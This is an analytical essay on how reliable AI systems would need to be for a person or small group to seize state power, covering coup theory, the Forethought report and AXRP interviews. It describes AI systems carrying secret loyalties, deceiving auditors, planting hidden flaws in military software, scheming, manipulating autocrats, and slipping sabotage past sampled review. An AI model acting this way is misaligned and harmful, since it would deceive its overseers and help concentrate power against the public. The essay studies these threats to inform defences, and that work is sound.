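# How Reliable AI Must Be for a Human Power Grab

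## The premise in dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

A power grab is an attempt by one person or a small group to take control of a state unlawfully. The would-be ruler may be a head of state, an army officer or the head of an AI company. Political scientists have long studied how power grabs succeed and fail. AI researchers have taken up the subject more recently because they suspect that capable AI would remove an old obstacle to such attempts.

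The obstacle to a power grab is that nobody rules alone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even a dictator needs soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and that this dependence spreads power across society. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Anyone acting on that scale has to convince a great many people that what they want done is good, or at least tolerable.

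Soldiers and officials sometimes defect, meaning they refuse orders or go over to the other side. Others shirk by doing less than the ruler ordered, or by serving private interests, while appearing to comply. Rulers who fear their own forces often keep several rival armed or intelligence services so that none can overthrow the ruler alone, a practice called counterbalancing.

Rulers need followers, and AI could replace them, so the argument goes that a power grab that runs on AI needs AI that obeys. How well the AI would have to obey is an open question, since human followers have never obeyed perfectly and rulers have still seized countries with their help.

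### Military and executive coups

A military coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of the government by part of the armed forces. In an executive coup, which some writers call a self-coup or *autogolpe*, a leader removes the checks on their own power, often gradually and partly through legal procedures. These leaders typically fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and rewrite the law to move power into their own office. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave Venezuela as the best example of the whole process. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but it is hard to name the day democracy ended.

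Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful military coups between 1950 and 2010. According to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 percent of those in Latin America had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000. Mature democracies have rarely had a military coup. Davidson told AXRP that they have been less secure against executive coups, though he considers those rare too.

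Officers who stage a military coup need obedience for hours or days, usually from people already under their command, while a leader who dismantles a constitution needs judges, officials and legislators to go along for years.

### How a minority can win

Some military coups have succeeded with very few soldiers, so the side with more guns does not always win. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, in which sixty troops deposed the president, and the 1981 coup in Ghana, which ten soldiers carried out.

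In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coups as coordination games, game theory's term for "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". He rejects two other accounts. Edward Luttwak, in an older, well-known study, treated a coup as a battle, which the more competent side wins. Other scholars treated it as a kind of election within the elite, which the more popular side wins. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on a dataset he assembled of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed.

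Suppose two garrison commanders both prefer the existing government. If both resist a coup, it collapses, and each gets an outcome worth 3. A commander who stands aside keeps rank and safety under the new regime, worth 1. A commander who resists alone faces prison or worse, say −5. If a commander assigns probability *p* to the other resisting, the expected value of resisting is 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is better than standing aside only if *p* is above 0.75. If each commander puts the chance at 70 percent, both stand aside and the coup succeeds even though neither wanted it. With the same preferences but estimates of 80 percent, both would resist and the coup would fail.

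The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is Singh's. There are two stable outcomes, and shared expectations determine which one occurs. Coup-makers therefore try to make it look as if they have already won, and defenders try to dispel that impression. Singh argues that senior generals succeed more often than junior officers because colleagues find their claims of wide support easier to believe. Many of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said they chose sides based on their own interests and the safety of their men, and that their politics had little to do with it.

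His other main case is the failed Soviet coup of 1991. As Orbach (2017) summarises it in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's camp persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were isolated and that soldiers were deserting them. Once the plotters came to believe that their troops would not obey, they called off the attack on parliament.

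Reviewers have found weak points in Singh's evidence. Orbach, a historian of coups in Germany and Japan, objects that seven of Singh's eight closely studied cases come from Ghana and that the sample begins only in 1950. In the two earlier coups Orbach knows best, belief mattered a great deal. German officers would not turn on Hitler in July 1944 once they knew he was alive, and the Japanese rising of February 1936 had no chance once the emperor opposed it. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels did broadcast to the nation from a television station, but President Erdoğan answered by phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, adds that the quantitative support rests on two correlates of success, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of past coups, and that high-ranking plotters might simply have more firepower.

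These objections narrow the theory but don't overturn its central point, that a minority can win if the majority stays passive. For AI, this means that how many of a country's forces must act for the would-be ruler is a separate question from how reliably each of them must do so. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of the AI systems in an army might be enough if the rest defaulted to inaction in a crisis.

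The theory does not apply to machines unchanged. As Sutton notes, it depends on officers caring more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their political beliefs. An autonomous weapon need not have this preference. How its developers trained it determines whether it joins, resists or does nothing when two people both claim to command it, and its expectations about other units may play no part.

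### The Forethought report and the AI it assumes

*AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, is the fullest statement of the argument that AI could replace a ruler's followers. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best human experts, for the same amount of computation, in the fields that matter for taking power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. These systems can also do physical work through robots, including the work of soldiers. The paper judges the AI that existed when it was published too limited to help much with a coup.

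The premise also assumes a large number of AI workers. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ computing operations per second available by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers, and the authors think the upper end is more plausible. The AIs would also work around the clock. A workforce that large makes it possible to imagine doing without human followers altogether.

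One of the three risk factors the authors identify is singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one person rather than an institution or the law. They do not expect this by default, since armies and governments will face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. But leaders have their own reasons to want personal obedience, and a crisis can cut scrutiny short. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify in advance, especially for a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of their scenarios, an army threatened by a rival power rushes robot soldiers into service. The developers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which takes priority when they conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

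A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person's interests. Like a spy, the system appears to serve the institution that employs it. The authors worry most about the head of an AI company, who could direct the company's internal AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of AI. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until the army was using a loyal system. In 2025 they thought this was very hard to do unnoticed in a prominent system, but they expected it to become easier once AI systems did most AI development.

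Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI systems. They could use them to plan a political strategy, find loopholes in a constitution or break into the computers of an army that someone else commands, all without replacing a single soldier or clerk. A head of state could combine such access with loyal human officials, and a company chief could use it to plant secret loyalties that outsiders cannot detect.

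These paths seem to need different amounts of obedience. Davidson and colleagues write in general terms of a workforce "unwaveringly loyal to one or a few persons", and they reserve the term secret loyalty for systems that pursue their controller's interests reliably and flexibly, which excludes a system with a few planted abnormal responses. Yet the robot soldiers in their scenario are loyal only because of an oversight in training, and the coup needs them to comply only when the order comes. Davidson and colleagues do not say how much less than unwavering loyalty a would-be ruler could accept.

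### Aligned to whom, and for how long

An AI system is aligned, in the sense used here, to the extent that it pursues the goals its developer or operator intends. The term often suggests good values as well, but this narrower sense does not require them. In a power grab, the relevant goals are the operator's, good or bad. Suppose a president tells the AI system that runs the tax service to find grounds for prosecuting every opposition newspaper. The system goes through the accounts, drops the cases that would embarrass the president in court, and asks before acting on a doubtful one. It is well aligned with its operator, even though that operator is a tyrant. A system that refused and cited the law would be less aligned with the president, but it would make the country safer.

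An AI system can fail a would-be ruler through incompetence, when it tries to follow orders but does so badly, or through disloyalty, when it acts for its own ends or for someone else. An especially awkward form of disloyalty is scheming, in which a system hides its own goals so it can act on them later. Either fault may also produce correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once from a shared cause, such as a flaw common to all copies of one model. Large numbers of human workers seldom make the same mistake at the same time.

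Davidson and colleagues maintain that the danger of a coup does not depend on strong assumptions about alignment. If developers learn to align AI, they can align it to one person. If they fail without noticing, someone may launch a coup with systems that only appear loyal, and it may succeed until those systems take power themselves. Only visible misalignment is likely to deter a would-be ruler. Apparent obedience could therefore be enough to start a power grab, but keeping power would depend on whether the systems were actually loyal.

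It is easiest for an AI system to appear obedient in small jobs. Task obedience means doing a bounded, specified job as ordered, and it gives no assurance about behaviour outside that job. The tax system shows task obedience when the president asks for one newspaper's unpaid bills by Friday and gets them. Deep reliability means doing what the operator wants over long, open-ended and unsupervised work, including in situations that nobody foresaw. The tax system would need deep reliability if the president left it in charge of the service for a year and, during that year, fell ill, lost a case in the highest court and saw ministers begin to issue their own orders. A good record on small jobs does not establish what the system would do in those circumstances.

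Researchers can measure part of the distance between the two. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps by itself. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The time horizon measures competence at tasks whose outcome someone can check, so an agent with a horizon of several days might still be disloyal.

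Supporters of the demanding view argue that a power grab that uses AI requires deep reliability, because the would-be ruler must leave AI systems to work unsupervised for long periods, in conditions no one could rehearse, where a single betrayal or blunder might make the attempt fail.

On the modest view, AI needs only task obedience, or only to be more reliable than human followers. Its supporters reason that much of a power grab consists of bounded jobs, and that rulers have always had to rely on people they could not fully trust.

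## The case that seizing power requires AI that can be deeply trusted

A would-be ruler who replaces soldiers with copies of one AI system depends entirely on that system. If it turns out to be disloyal, there may be nobody else to call on, whereas a ruler with a hundred thousand soldiers can survive the betrayal of a few hundred. This is the main worry behind the demanding view. The parts of the argument come from a piece of fiction, an online discussion and a podcast interview, which were mostly about other questions.

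### A company head who takes over

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenarios about the arrival of superhuman AI, has also published a story in which the head of an AI company becomes the effective ruler of the United States. Team members' guesses at the chance of a company head using AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming AI does not itself take over. Their guesses are higher when they also include small groups seizing power.

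The story depends on two assumptions about AI. Assumption (A) is that developers solve alignment in time, so the most advanced systems have the goals their developers intend. Assumption (B) is that it remains hard to assess an AI system's goals with confidence, so nobody catches the coup while it is under way. Tests might fail because the systems recognise or sabotage them, or the responsible institutions might never run tests that would have worked. The story also assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the head of that company wants power.

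By the middle of 2027, the head of a fictional firm called OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He lacks the skill to plant a secret loyalty to himself in the firm's AI and does not dare ask his engineers, so he gives the job to Agent-3, the AI system that already does most of the firm's research. Its successor, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's published rules but secretly serves him. Later that year, a committee of officials and company representatives takes over the main decisions, and he loses his special access. Agent-4 still passes the loyalty on to Agent-5, which deceives auditors from rival companies, spreads through the economy and the government, and leaves hidden flaws in the software of the army's autonomous weapons. The company head eventually controls the presidency from behind the scenes, without needing to order a coup.

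In this story, he needs AI systems that are loyal to him, not just obedient on assigned tasks. They have to serve him for more than a year, often out of his sight, through a government intervention, a forced merger of rival projects, hostile audits and a presidential election. His initial instructions could have covered few of these events. The loyalty also has to survive each transfer from one system to the next. If each transfer independently has a 90 percent chance of preserving it, the chance that it survives all three, into Agent-4, into Agent-5 and into the weapons software, is 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

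Real armed forces might need many more transfers than that. Davidson told AXRP that he expects hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of different kinds of military equipment. A general-purpose model that helped design them would have to put them all under one small group's control without being caught by reviewers who are already looking for foreign sabotage. He thought this might be very hard, and also hard to predict.

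The AI Futures Project admits that (A) and (B) are in tension, since it is unclear how developers could make sure an AI system has the right goals if nobody can tell what its goals are. The group says that believing both is fairly common at the leading AI companies, but that safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about (A). The group itself thinks (A) might very well be false.

The two assumptions can both be true, because a training method may work before anyone can confirm that it has. But the company head also needs grounds for believing that the method worked on his system. The opacity that hides the plot from the government also hides the system's goals from him. The authors note that, from the outside, a takeover by a man with loyal AI looks basically identical to one in which the AI exploits him and turns on him later. He "may need to be unreasonably confident" to go ahead,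 and they suggest that this could deter people like him.

They see a further obstacle for him if alignment proves difficult. If it requires a slowdown coordinated by the government, officials would probably be closely watching what happens inside the company, which would make it harder for him to do anything nefarious there.

### Nobody to check the machine

An honest company that doubts its AI can have engineers read the records of what the system did and outside auditors test it. A would-be ruler mostly cannot ask for such help. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at Redwood Research and a co-author of the report by Davidson and colleagues, wrote in an online discussion of that report that people who attempt a coup with AI will "have to trust the AI to seize power". They cannot easily use humans to control the AI at the same time, because most humans oppose what they are trying to do.

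If the would-be ruler tells the people checking the AI about the plot, any of them may expose it, but if he hides what he has asked the AI to do, they cannot tell whether its odd behaviour is treachery or obedience. The AI Futures Project considers a version of its story in which the company head recruits a few senior colleagues, such as the chief of security and the head of alignment. They might be able to examine the system for him, but he would again depend on the loyalty of a handful of people, and he would also have to trust their technical judgment.

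Finnveden was discussing how a human power grab would affect the danger that AI takes over for itself, not trying to show that nobody would dare attempt one. He concluded that anyone who did would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power for themselves. He inferred from this that if the systems took a country and then handed it to the person who had given the order, that would be good evidence that alignment was going well.

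Another participant disputed the inference in a reply that Finnveden quotes, asking why a disloyal AI that had found it convenient to take over the United States through a human would stop finding humans useful at that moment. It might keep the new leader in place while it gathered more power. Finnveden largely conceded the point ("Yeah, I suppose") and said the disagreement was becoming one about definitions. If a leader believes he is in charge, but the AI systems keep him only because he is convenient for international politics, that could count as a human takeover or an AI takeover.

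The critic was right that a successful coup is weak evidence of the AI's loyalty, because a disloyal AI that is waiting for a better moment would behave much like a loyal one in the early days. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the AI is loyal. If a disloyal AI would always seize power openly at the first chance, seeing the leader still in office after the coup would raise that probability to 100 percent. But if a disloyal AI would keep the leader on for a while in 80 percent of cases, the same observation would raise it only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 65 percent.

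The critic also thought that stronger evidence pointed the other way. A country where such a coup could succeed would have neglected precautions that nearly everyone had reason to want, such as alignment audits and good information security. Some of these precautions also reduce the risk from disloyal AI, so a would-be ruler who saw that a coup could succeed should perhaps take it as a bad sign about his own AI systems.

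### The autocrat as puppet

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar worry about autocrats already in power. He argues in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. An AI system that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaigning organisations. An autocrat has usually subdued such bodies, so an AI that learned to manipulate him would meet much less resistance. He could become its puppet while every order still went out in his name.

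Harari thinks this is far more likely than the robot rebellions of science fiction. In his view, all that is missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. As Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of his book on information and power, puts it, "You can't send an AI to the gulag," so the usual methods of intimidation would be of little help to these leaders.

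Harari's argument is based on the structure of governments, and no autocrat has yet tested it. It also applies to power grabs. A would-be ruler who succeeds has removed or weakened the institutions that might have stopped a disloyal AI, so he most needs to trust his AI systems when no one else can restrain them.

### Obedience before and after the AI has power

A long record of good service does not supply the missing trust, because an AI system earns that record while people can still correct it or switch it off. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay about developers who are not planning a coup, describes the same problem. In its example, developers direct AI agents to prevent a takeover and give them very broad powers to do so, in the extreme case enough for the agents to take over themselves. The agents had few such powers in training, so trusting them means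 betting that they will keep following instructions in circumstances utterly unlike those in which they learned to.

The essay calls it at least plausible that the habit will extend that far by default, with today's ordinary training methods. If so, a would-be ruler may get deep reliability without any special effort. The demanding view could then be right about how reliable the AI must be for a power grab and still give the public very little protection, because it does not cover whether such AI will exist or whether a would-be ruler could recognise it.

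### Is 95 percent enough?

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued in his interview with Davidson that a company that manages to plant a secret loyalty should recognize the risk of scheming. The company has shown that an AI system can hide its goals and pursue them, which is the ability scheming requires. It should therefore worry that the system it believes to be loyal is secretly working for itself, and that the system will keep any power it wins for the company.

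Davidson distinguishes the ability to scheme from the inclination to do so. The company might have studied the system's internal workings throughout training and found no sign of hostile goals. It might not even have evidence that the system can scheme, because developers could teach it to pass the tests that outsiders use while the company kept back more sophisticated tests that the system had never learned to pass. Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming does. A huge workforce of AI researchers could spend a long time working out how to train a system to deceive its examiners, whereas a schemer would have to work out the deception by itself and get it right without practice.

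This reply partly eases the tension between (A) and (B), because it lets the company see more than its auditors do. It fits a company with a capable research team that is in on the plan. The lone company head in the AI Futures Project's story is in a worse position, because he cannot do the technical work and relies mainly on another AI for assurance about the first.

Filan then imagined the head of an AI company who is 95 percent confident that its system has no hidden goals. If he starts a coup, he takes a 5 percent chance of hastening a catastrophe caused by AI. Filan said people in that job seem to have "relatively cushy lives", and someone with so much to lose might want to be more than 95 percent sure.

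Davidson answered that the company would be running much of this risk anyway. It would have tested the model and decided to release it, accepting perhaps a 5 percent or 0.5 percent risk of misalignment. The decision therefore depends on how much risk the coup adds. He granted that training the system to be loyal to one person would teach it some alarming skills in deception, but he did not see why it would make the system more likely to be misaligned. He admitted that he had not thought the question through.

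Filan replied that besides planting the loyalty, the company head has to spread the system more widely and give it more chances to gain power than he otherwise would. Davidson called this a good point that he had not thought of. Someone planning a coup probably would want to get his AI into the armed forces before his competitors did, since he could hardly count on the coup succeeding if a rival's systems ran half the army. A company head who feared misalignment enough to keep his AI out of the army would have the same reason not to put it there for a coup.

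Davidson conceded no more than that. He started from the assumption that AI companies will deploy their systems everywhere because they are not very worried about misalignment, and a company head who is not worried about it will not be deterred from a coup. Filan conceded in turn that if a coup required only a fifth more deployment than the company had planned, the extra risk would probably not be decisive.

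### When an attempt pays

A simple decision rule shows what the two men disagreed about. Let victory be worth 1 to the would-be ruler and defeat 0, and let *S* be the value of his present position on the same scale. Assume that a loyal AI gives him a 90 percent chance of winning and that a disloyal one guarantees defeat. If he puts the probability that the AI is loyal at *p*, the attempt has an expected value of 0.9*p*. It is better than keeping his present position only if 0.9*p* is greater than *S*, so *p* must be greater than *S*/0.9.

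A rich and admired company head whose present life is worth 0.7 needs an AI that is at least 78 percent likely to be loyal. A president who expects to go to prison on leaving office, and whose position is worth perhaps 0.2, needs only 22 percent, so he could rationally act with an AI that he thinks will probably betray him. The 73 percent chance of loyalty that remains after three imperfect transfers is too low for the company head but far more than the president needs.

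A person's position can also change quickly. The company head in the AI Futures story is powerful and successful, but he acts when he does because he thinks the government is about to sideline him. Each sign that he is losing control lowers *S*, which lowers the reliability he needs. The AI's competence matters too. Someone with an *S* of 0.7 should not attempt a power grab if even a loyal AI would give him only a 60 percent chance of winning.

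On these numbers, Filan's 95 percent would be enough for almost anybody, since it makes the attempt worth 0.855. His objection needs the further premise, suggested by his mention of catastrophe, that betrayal by the AI could be far worse than an ordinary defeat. If betrayal has a value of −5 instead of 0, the attempt is worthwhile only if 0.9*p* − 5(1 − *p*) is greater than *S*. The company head then needs a probability of about 97 percent, and the desperate president about 88 percent. So 95 percent is too low for someone as comfortable as the company head, but it is still enough for the president, who may not care about the catastrophe at all.

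Davidson's reply changes the value of not attempting a coup. If a disloyal AI would take over whether or not anybody attempted one, staying put protects the company head only if the AI is loyal, so his present position is worth *pS* instead of *S*. The harm from betrayal is the same on both sides and cancels out. He is left comparing 0.9*p* with *pS*, and the attempt is worthwhile whenever *S* is below 0.9, however unlikely the AI is to be loyal. If betrayal again counts as 0 and a disloyal AI would take over without a coup in only half of cases, a company head with *S* = 0.7 needs the AI to be about 64 percent likely to be loyal, compared with 78 percent in the original calculation.

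The need for trust deters a would-be ruler only to the extent that he thinks his plot would add to the danger. It works best on people who are well off, take misalignment seriously and believe their AI would be safe if they did not plot. It does much less to deter a leader who faces ruin, or one who thinks somebody else is about to release dangerous AI anyway. And *p* is only what the would-be ruler believes, so he may go ahead even though the AI is not loyal to him.

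## The case that obedience in narrow tasks is enough

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described an executive coup that doesn't require AI with secret loyalties. In his scenario, the United States is in a tense standoff with China and is rushing AI into its armed forces. The president argues that military AI should obey him as commander-in-chief, because that is how the chain of command works and drones have never had to check whether an order is legal. Critics object that he could use such machines to stage a coup, but he has many supporters and a record of punishing people who cross him, so he gets his way. After that, the strategy is obvious enough that he doesn't need AI to devise it.

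A president who wants autonomous weapons to follow orders is asking for less change than critics who want them to refuse illegal ones. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that existing military AI only followed instructions, and that human operators were responsible for staying within the law. If an army wanted its weapons to refuse illegal orders, it would have to trust them to judge whether an order is legal, which they had never done before, and its commanders might not want to.

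Filan suggested that the law might even support the president. Under the unitary executive theory, a prominent reading of the US Constitution, the president personally controls the whole executive branch. Davidson answered that the framers clearly meant the Constitution to limit presidential control of the army. But they did not foresee robot soldiers, and he could not be confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid a robot army that obeyed one person. So the president can act openly, and his machines do not have to deceive auditors or pass a hidden loyalty on to their successors, as the company head's AI had to in the AI Futures Project's story.

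Davidson expects a would-be ruler who controls the machines to use as little force as he can, because he gains from looking legitimate. He ignores limits on his power one after another. When people protest, he orders drones to clear the streets. He replaces uncooperative officials with AI, and he dismisses or jails anyone who openly refuses. Each order is specific, and by the next morning he can see whether the machines carried it out. This mostly requires task obedience, although he also needs the machines not to turn on him between orders.

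Opponents with equally good AI could do little about it. Davidson points out that the government controls the robots and decides what software runs on them. A rival AI could analyse and advise, but it would have no legal authority to act. Davidson is much less sure that a president could succeed with excellent AI advice but no loyal machines. He also thinks that leaders in countries such as China and Russia have already completed at least half the steps in an executive coup, which leaves less for the machines to do.

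### Better than the soldiers it replaces

A would-be ruler compares AI with the people he would otherwise have to use. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel are very strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too. An AI that carried out an illegal order half the time would be more useful to a president than a brigade that nearly always refused. Where soldiers usually obey such orders, the AI would have to be much more reliable.

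Rulers have gone to some trouble to make their enforcers slightly more obedient. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes an old practice of recruiting police or imperial enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they would control, so that resentment would make them readier to be brutal. It argues that autonomous weapons would offer the same advantage on a large scale, along with secret police who are hard to bribe.

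Suppose a plot needs all ten of its units to carry out their orders. If each human unit independently has an 80 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Machines that each independently obey 90 percent of the time would raise this to about 35 percent, tripling the plotter's chances even though the machines are still far from dependable. Copies of one model may instead all obey or all fail together, which would raise the chance to 90 percent. But if the plot needs only one of the ten units, failing together lowers the plotter's chances. Ten independent human units would almost certainly supply one that obeys, while the machines would have a 10 percent chance of supplying none.

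*Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d'État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, a parody on the online forum LessWrong, applies the kind of argument people make about powerful AI escaping control to dictators and their subjects. It considers countries with at least a thousand times Dunbar's number of people, or about 150,000. Dunbar's number, roughly 150, is an estimate of how many relationships one person can keep up.

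According to the post, the parts of such a country act to achieve outcomes, because running industries and armies requires it. New circumstances keep shifting power in dangerous ways. Fear is an imprecise way to secure loyalty because it leaves much of what people want undetermined, and oversight is hard. Rebellion is therefore inevitable, and we should find few or no dictatorships or absolute monarchies in any period of history.

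Many dictators have taken and kept power without fully reliable subordinates, so the argument that a human power grab requires fully reliable AI must prove too much. Francisco Franco ruled Spain from the end of its civil war in 1939 until he died in 1975, although he could not know what his generals were thinking. Imperfect control over millions of people was enough for him to stay in power, so someone else might manage with imperfect control over machines.

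But Franco's subjects found it hard to organise and were afraid of prison, whereas copies of an AI model might coordinate easily and would not be deterred by prison. The systems that Davidson and colleagues have in mind would also outperform the best human experts, and no dictator has ruled a population in which every member could do that. The parody refutes the idea that a ruler must lose power if he cannot fully control his followers, but it cannot show how much control he would need over followers so unlike Franco's.

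Soldiers and officials also do more for a ruler than obey. In the discussion below *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one commenter objected that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people that the government is legitimate, and saw no reason why robots should be better at it. The commenter thought that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was basically willing to kill everyone nearby. Another replied that legitimacy matters less once robots can guard the resources needed to build more robots. That reply assumes machines that can run much of an economy, which requires much more ability than clearing a street.

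### Fewer people to persuade

In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), the philosopher David Hume asked how the few govern the many so easily, when the many always have more force. He answered that rulers depend on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals against their will, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

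Hume held that a despot needs the willing support of very few people but cannot rule without them. Davidson and colleagues imagine AI replacing all of them. On the modest view, AI needs to replace only some, since each person replaced is one fewer who might expose the plot. If each recruit has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it, a plot of fifty people stays secret with a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. With ten people, the probability is about 60 percent. Even if the AI that replaced the other forty had a 20 percent chance of giving the plot away, the probability of secrecy would be about 48 percent, roughly six times as high as with fifty people.

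Davidson also sees a political benefit in needing fewer people. Someone attempting an executive coup usually has to give supporters an ideology to rally behind, or at least a plausible excuse for each step. A leader with fewer supporters to keep happy can be more brazen.

An ordinary obedient system could replace some of these people. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want further ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical instructions that break no law, possibly including an instruction to plant a secret loyalty in the next generation of AI. It has no special devotion to the head of the company, but he no longer has to explain himself to the engineers. Task obedience is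 enough for this first system, but the plan still requires deep reliability from the next generation, which has to keep the secret and act on it much later.

In another of their scenarios, most officers in an army have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officials break into it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The plotters then seize the main government buildings, and the rest of the army puts up no serious resistance. The AI only has to mislead the officers outside the plot once, because their own hesitation then keeps them from acting. Singh's coup-makers tried to shift expectations in the same way by radio.

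But each person left in a smaller plot matters more. A ruler with fifty accomplices can lose one and carry on. If he has three, and only one of them knows how to change the machines' instructions, he has to keep that person happy, just as Hume's emperor had to keep his guards happy.

### Repression as a series of small jobs

Much of the work of repression is clerical, such as transcribing calls, matching faces to identity cards, sorting messages by subject and summarising files. Davidson told AXRP that a surveillance state involves "lots of somewhat narrowly defined tasks". He was discussing whether companies could sell AI with built-in restrictions to countries at risk of a coup, and he thought such narrow tasks would make the restrictions very complicated to design.

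Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to remove that limit, so that a leader could enforce tax or licensing laws rigorously against opponents and leave friends alone. An AI system can check whether a newspaper has paid its taxes without being told that only hostile newspapers are checked. The leader can have a lawyer read the findings before anyone acts on them.

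Splitting up the work also makes it harder for an AI system to recognise what it is part of. Davidson and colleagues warn that some steps towards a coup can be hard to tell apart from legal activity such as lobbying, and that looking for weaknesses in software is a first step towards either repairing or attacking it. A system trained to refuse to help with a coup might therefore fail to detect a problem in any single session. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep logs and review them for patterns across many sessions, alongside information about each user's role and duties.

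A small staff could supervise much of this work by checking random samples, which would catch common mistakes but would probably miss a rare act of sabotage. Suppose an AI system assesses 100,000 files a day and a reviewer can check 100. Ten reviewers could check 1,000 files, or 1 percent. If the system gets 5 percent of files wrong, they will find about fifty errors a day and can have the system corrected. If it deliberately alters one important file, they have only a 1 percent chance of checking that file.

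Someone also has to choose the jobs, assign them and combine the results. If people do this, the ruler still depends on officials who can see the whole plan. If an AI system does it, that system is doing long, open-ended work, which requires deep reliability. The argument from small jobs therefore conflicts with the argument from a smaller group, because a ruler who dismisses his officials also loses the people who could divide up the work and check it. He can do some of it himself, but running a country involves far more decisions than one person can review.

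### If a tenth obey and the rest do nothing

Filan suggested that a coup would be harder if a country's AI systems were as diverse as its people. Davidson replied that a plotter might need only 10 percent of them to be secretly loyal, if the other 90 percent would "defer to inaction" in a chaotic constitutional crisis. The loyal systems would create a fait accompli, and nobody would block it. Filan agreed.

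Singh describes how a minority can win while the majority stays passive, and the claim extends this account to machines. One tactic Davidson took from Singh's book is to call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them they have all agreed to a coup. Each general sees the others say nothing and concludes that they must be in favour.

Human bystanders like these hesitate because they watch one another, but an autonomous weapon stands aside only if its developers trained it to or somebody has disabled it. The plotter therefore needs nine-tenths of the force to stay inactive at a moment when rival authorities may be sending contradictory orders. Davidson's version requires less loyalty but adds a large reliability requirement.

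Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous units, of which 100 are loyal to the plotter and 900 are supposed to stand aside. If each of the 900 has a 1 percent chance of intervening, about nine will, and the loyal units will outnumber them eleven to one. At a little over 11 percent, the two sides are equal. Failures among the bystanders hurt the plotter much more than failures among his own units. If a fifth of the loyal units do nothing, he still has 80, but if a fifth of the bystanders intervene, he faces 180 opponents. If the 900 run the same software, they may all make the same choice, whether to stand aside or to intervene.

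Training meant to prevent coups may produce AI systems that stand by while one happens. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to follow the law, which includes not participating in military coups. A weapon that learned only to stay out of coups, and not to obey a lawful order to defend the legislature, would stand aside instead of fighting the plotter. Davidson told AXRP that there is no neutral default. Once a government has automated its army, the army's developers will have built in some answer to whom it supports in a constitutional crisis, even if they never discussed it.

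Hacking could also keep an army from acting. Davidson and colleagues consider an attacker who disables some military systems and seizes control of others. This might be possible if one company's AI had designed most of the systems in a hurry and reused the same software. The attacker would not need to know how the disabled machines had been trained to behave in a crisis, but the attack would have to work on most of the army at once.

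Davidson also suggested a safeguard that would make the 10 percent plan much harder. One company's AI could control each robot while another company's AI could shut the robot down. The plotter would then need the second AI to do nothing when his loyal robots began to move. If the two companies had trained their AIs separately, a secret loyalty in one would not make a secret loyalty in the other much more likely.

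The 10 percent claim is more convincing for an army that is only partly automated. A small robot force might capture the capital while human officers elsewhere wondered what their colleagues would do. The robots would have to obey for only a few hours, and the plotters would not need control over the officers who stood by.

Even so, human officers may be less reluctant to fight robots than to fight fellow soldiers. A garrison commander who would never fire on a neighbouring regiment might be willing to fire on a column of robots if he thought he could beat it.

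### Whether to arm the machines

In the minimal coup, the president's machines do what one person wants, and Filan observed that the technology for this "is just alignment". He wondered whether alignment research might therefore fail to prevent such a coup, or even help bring it about.

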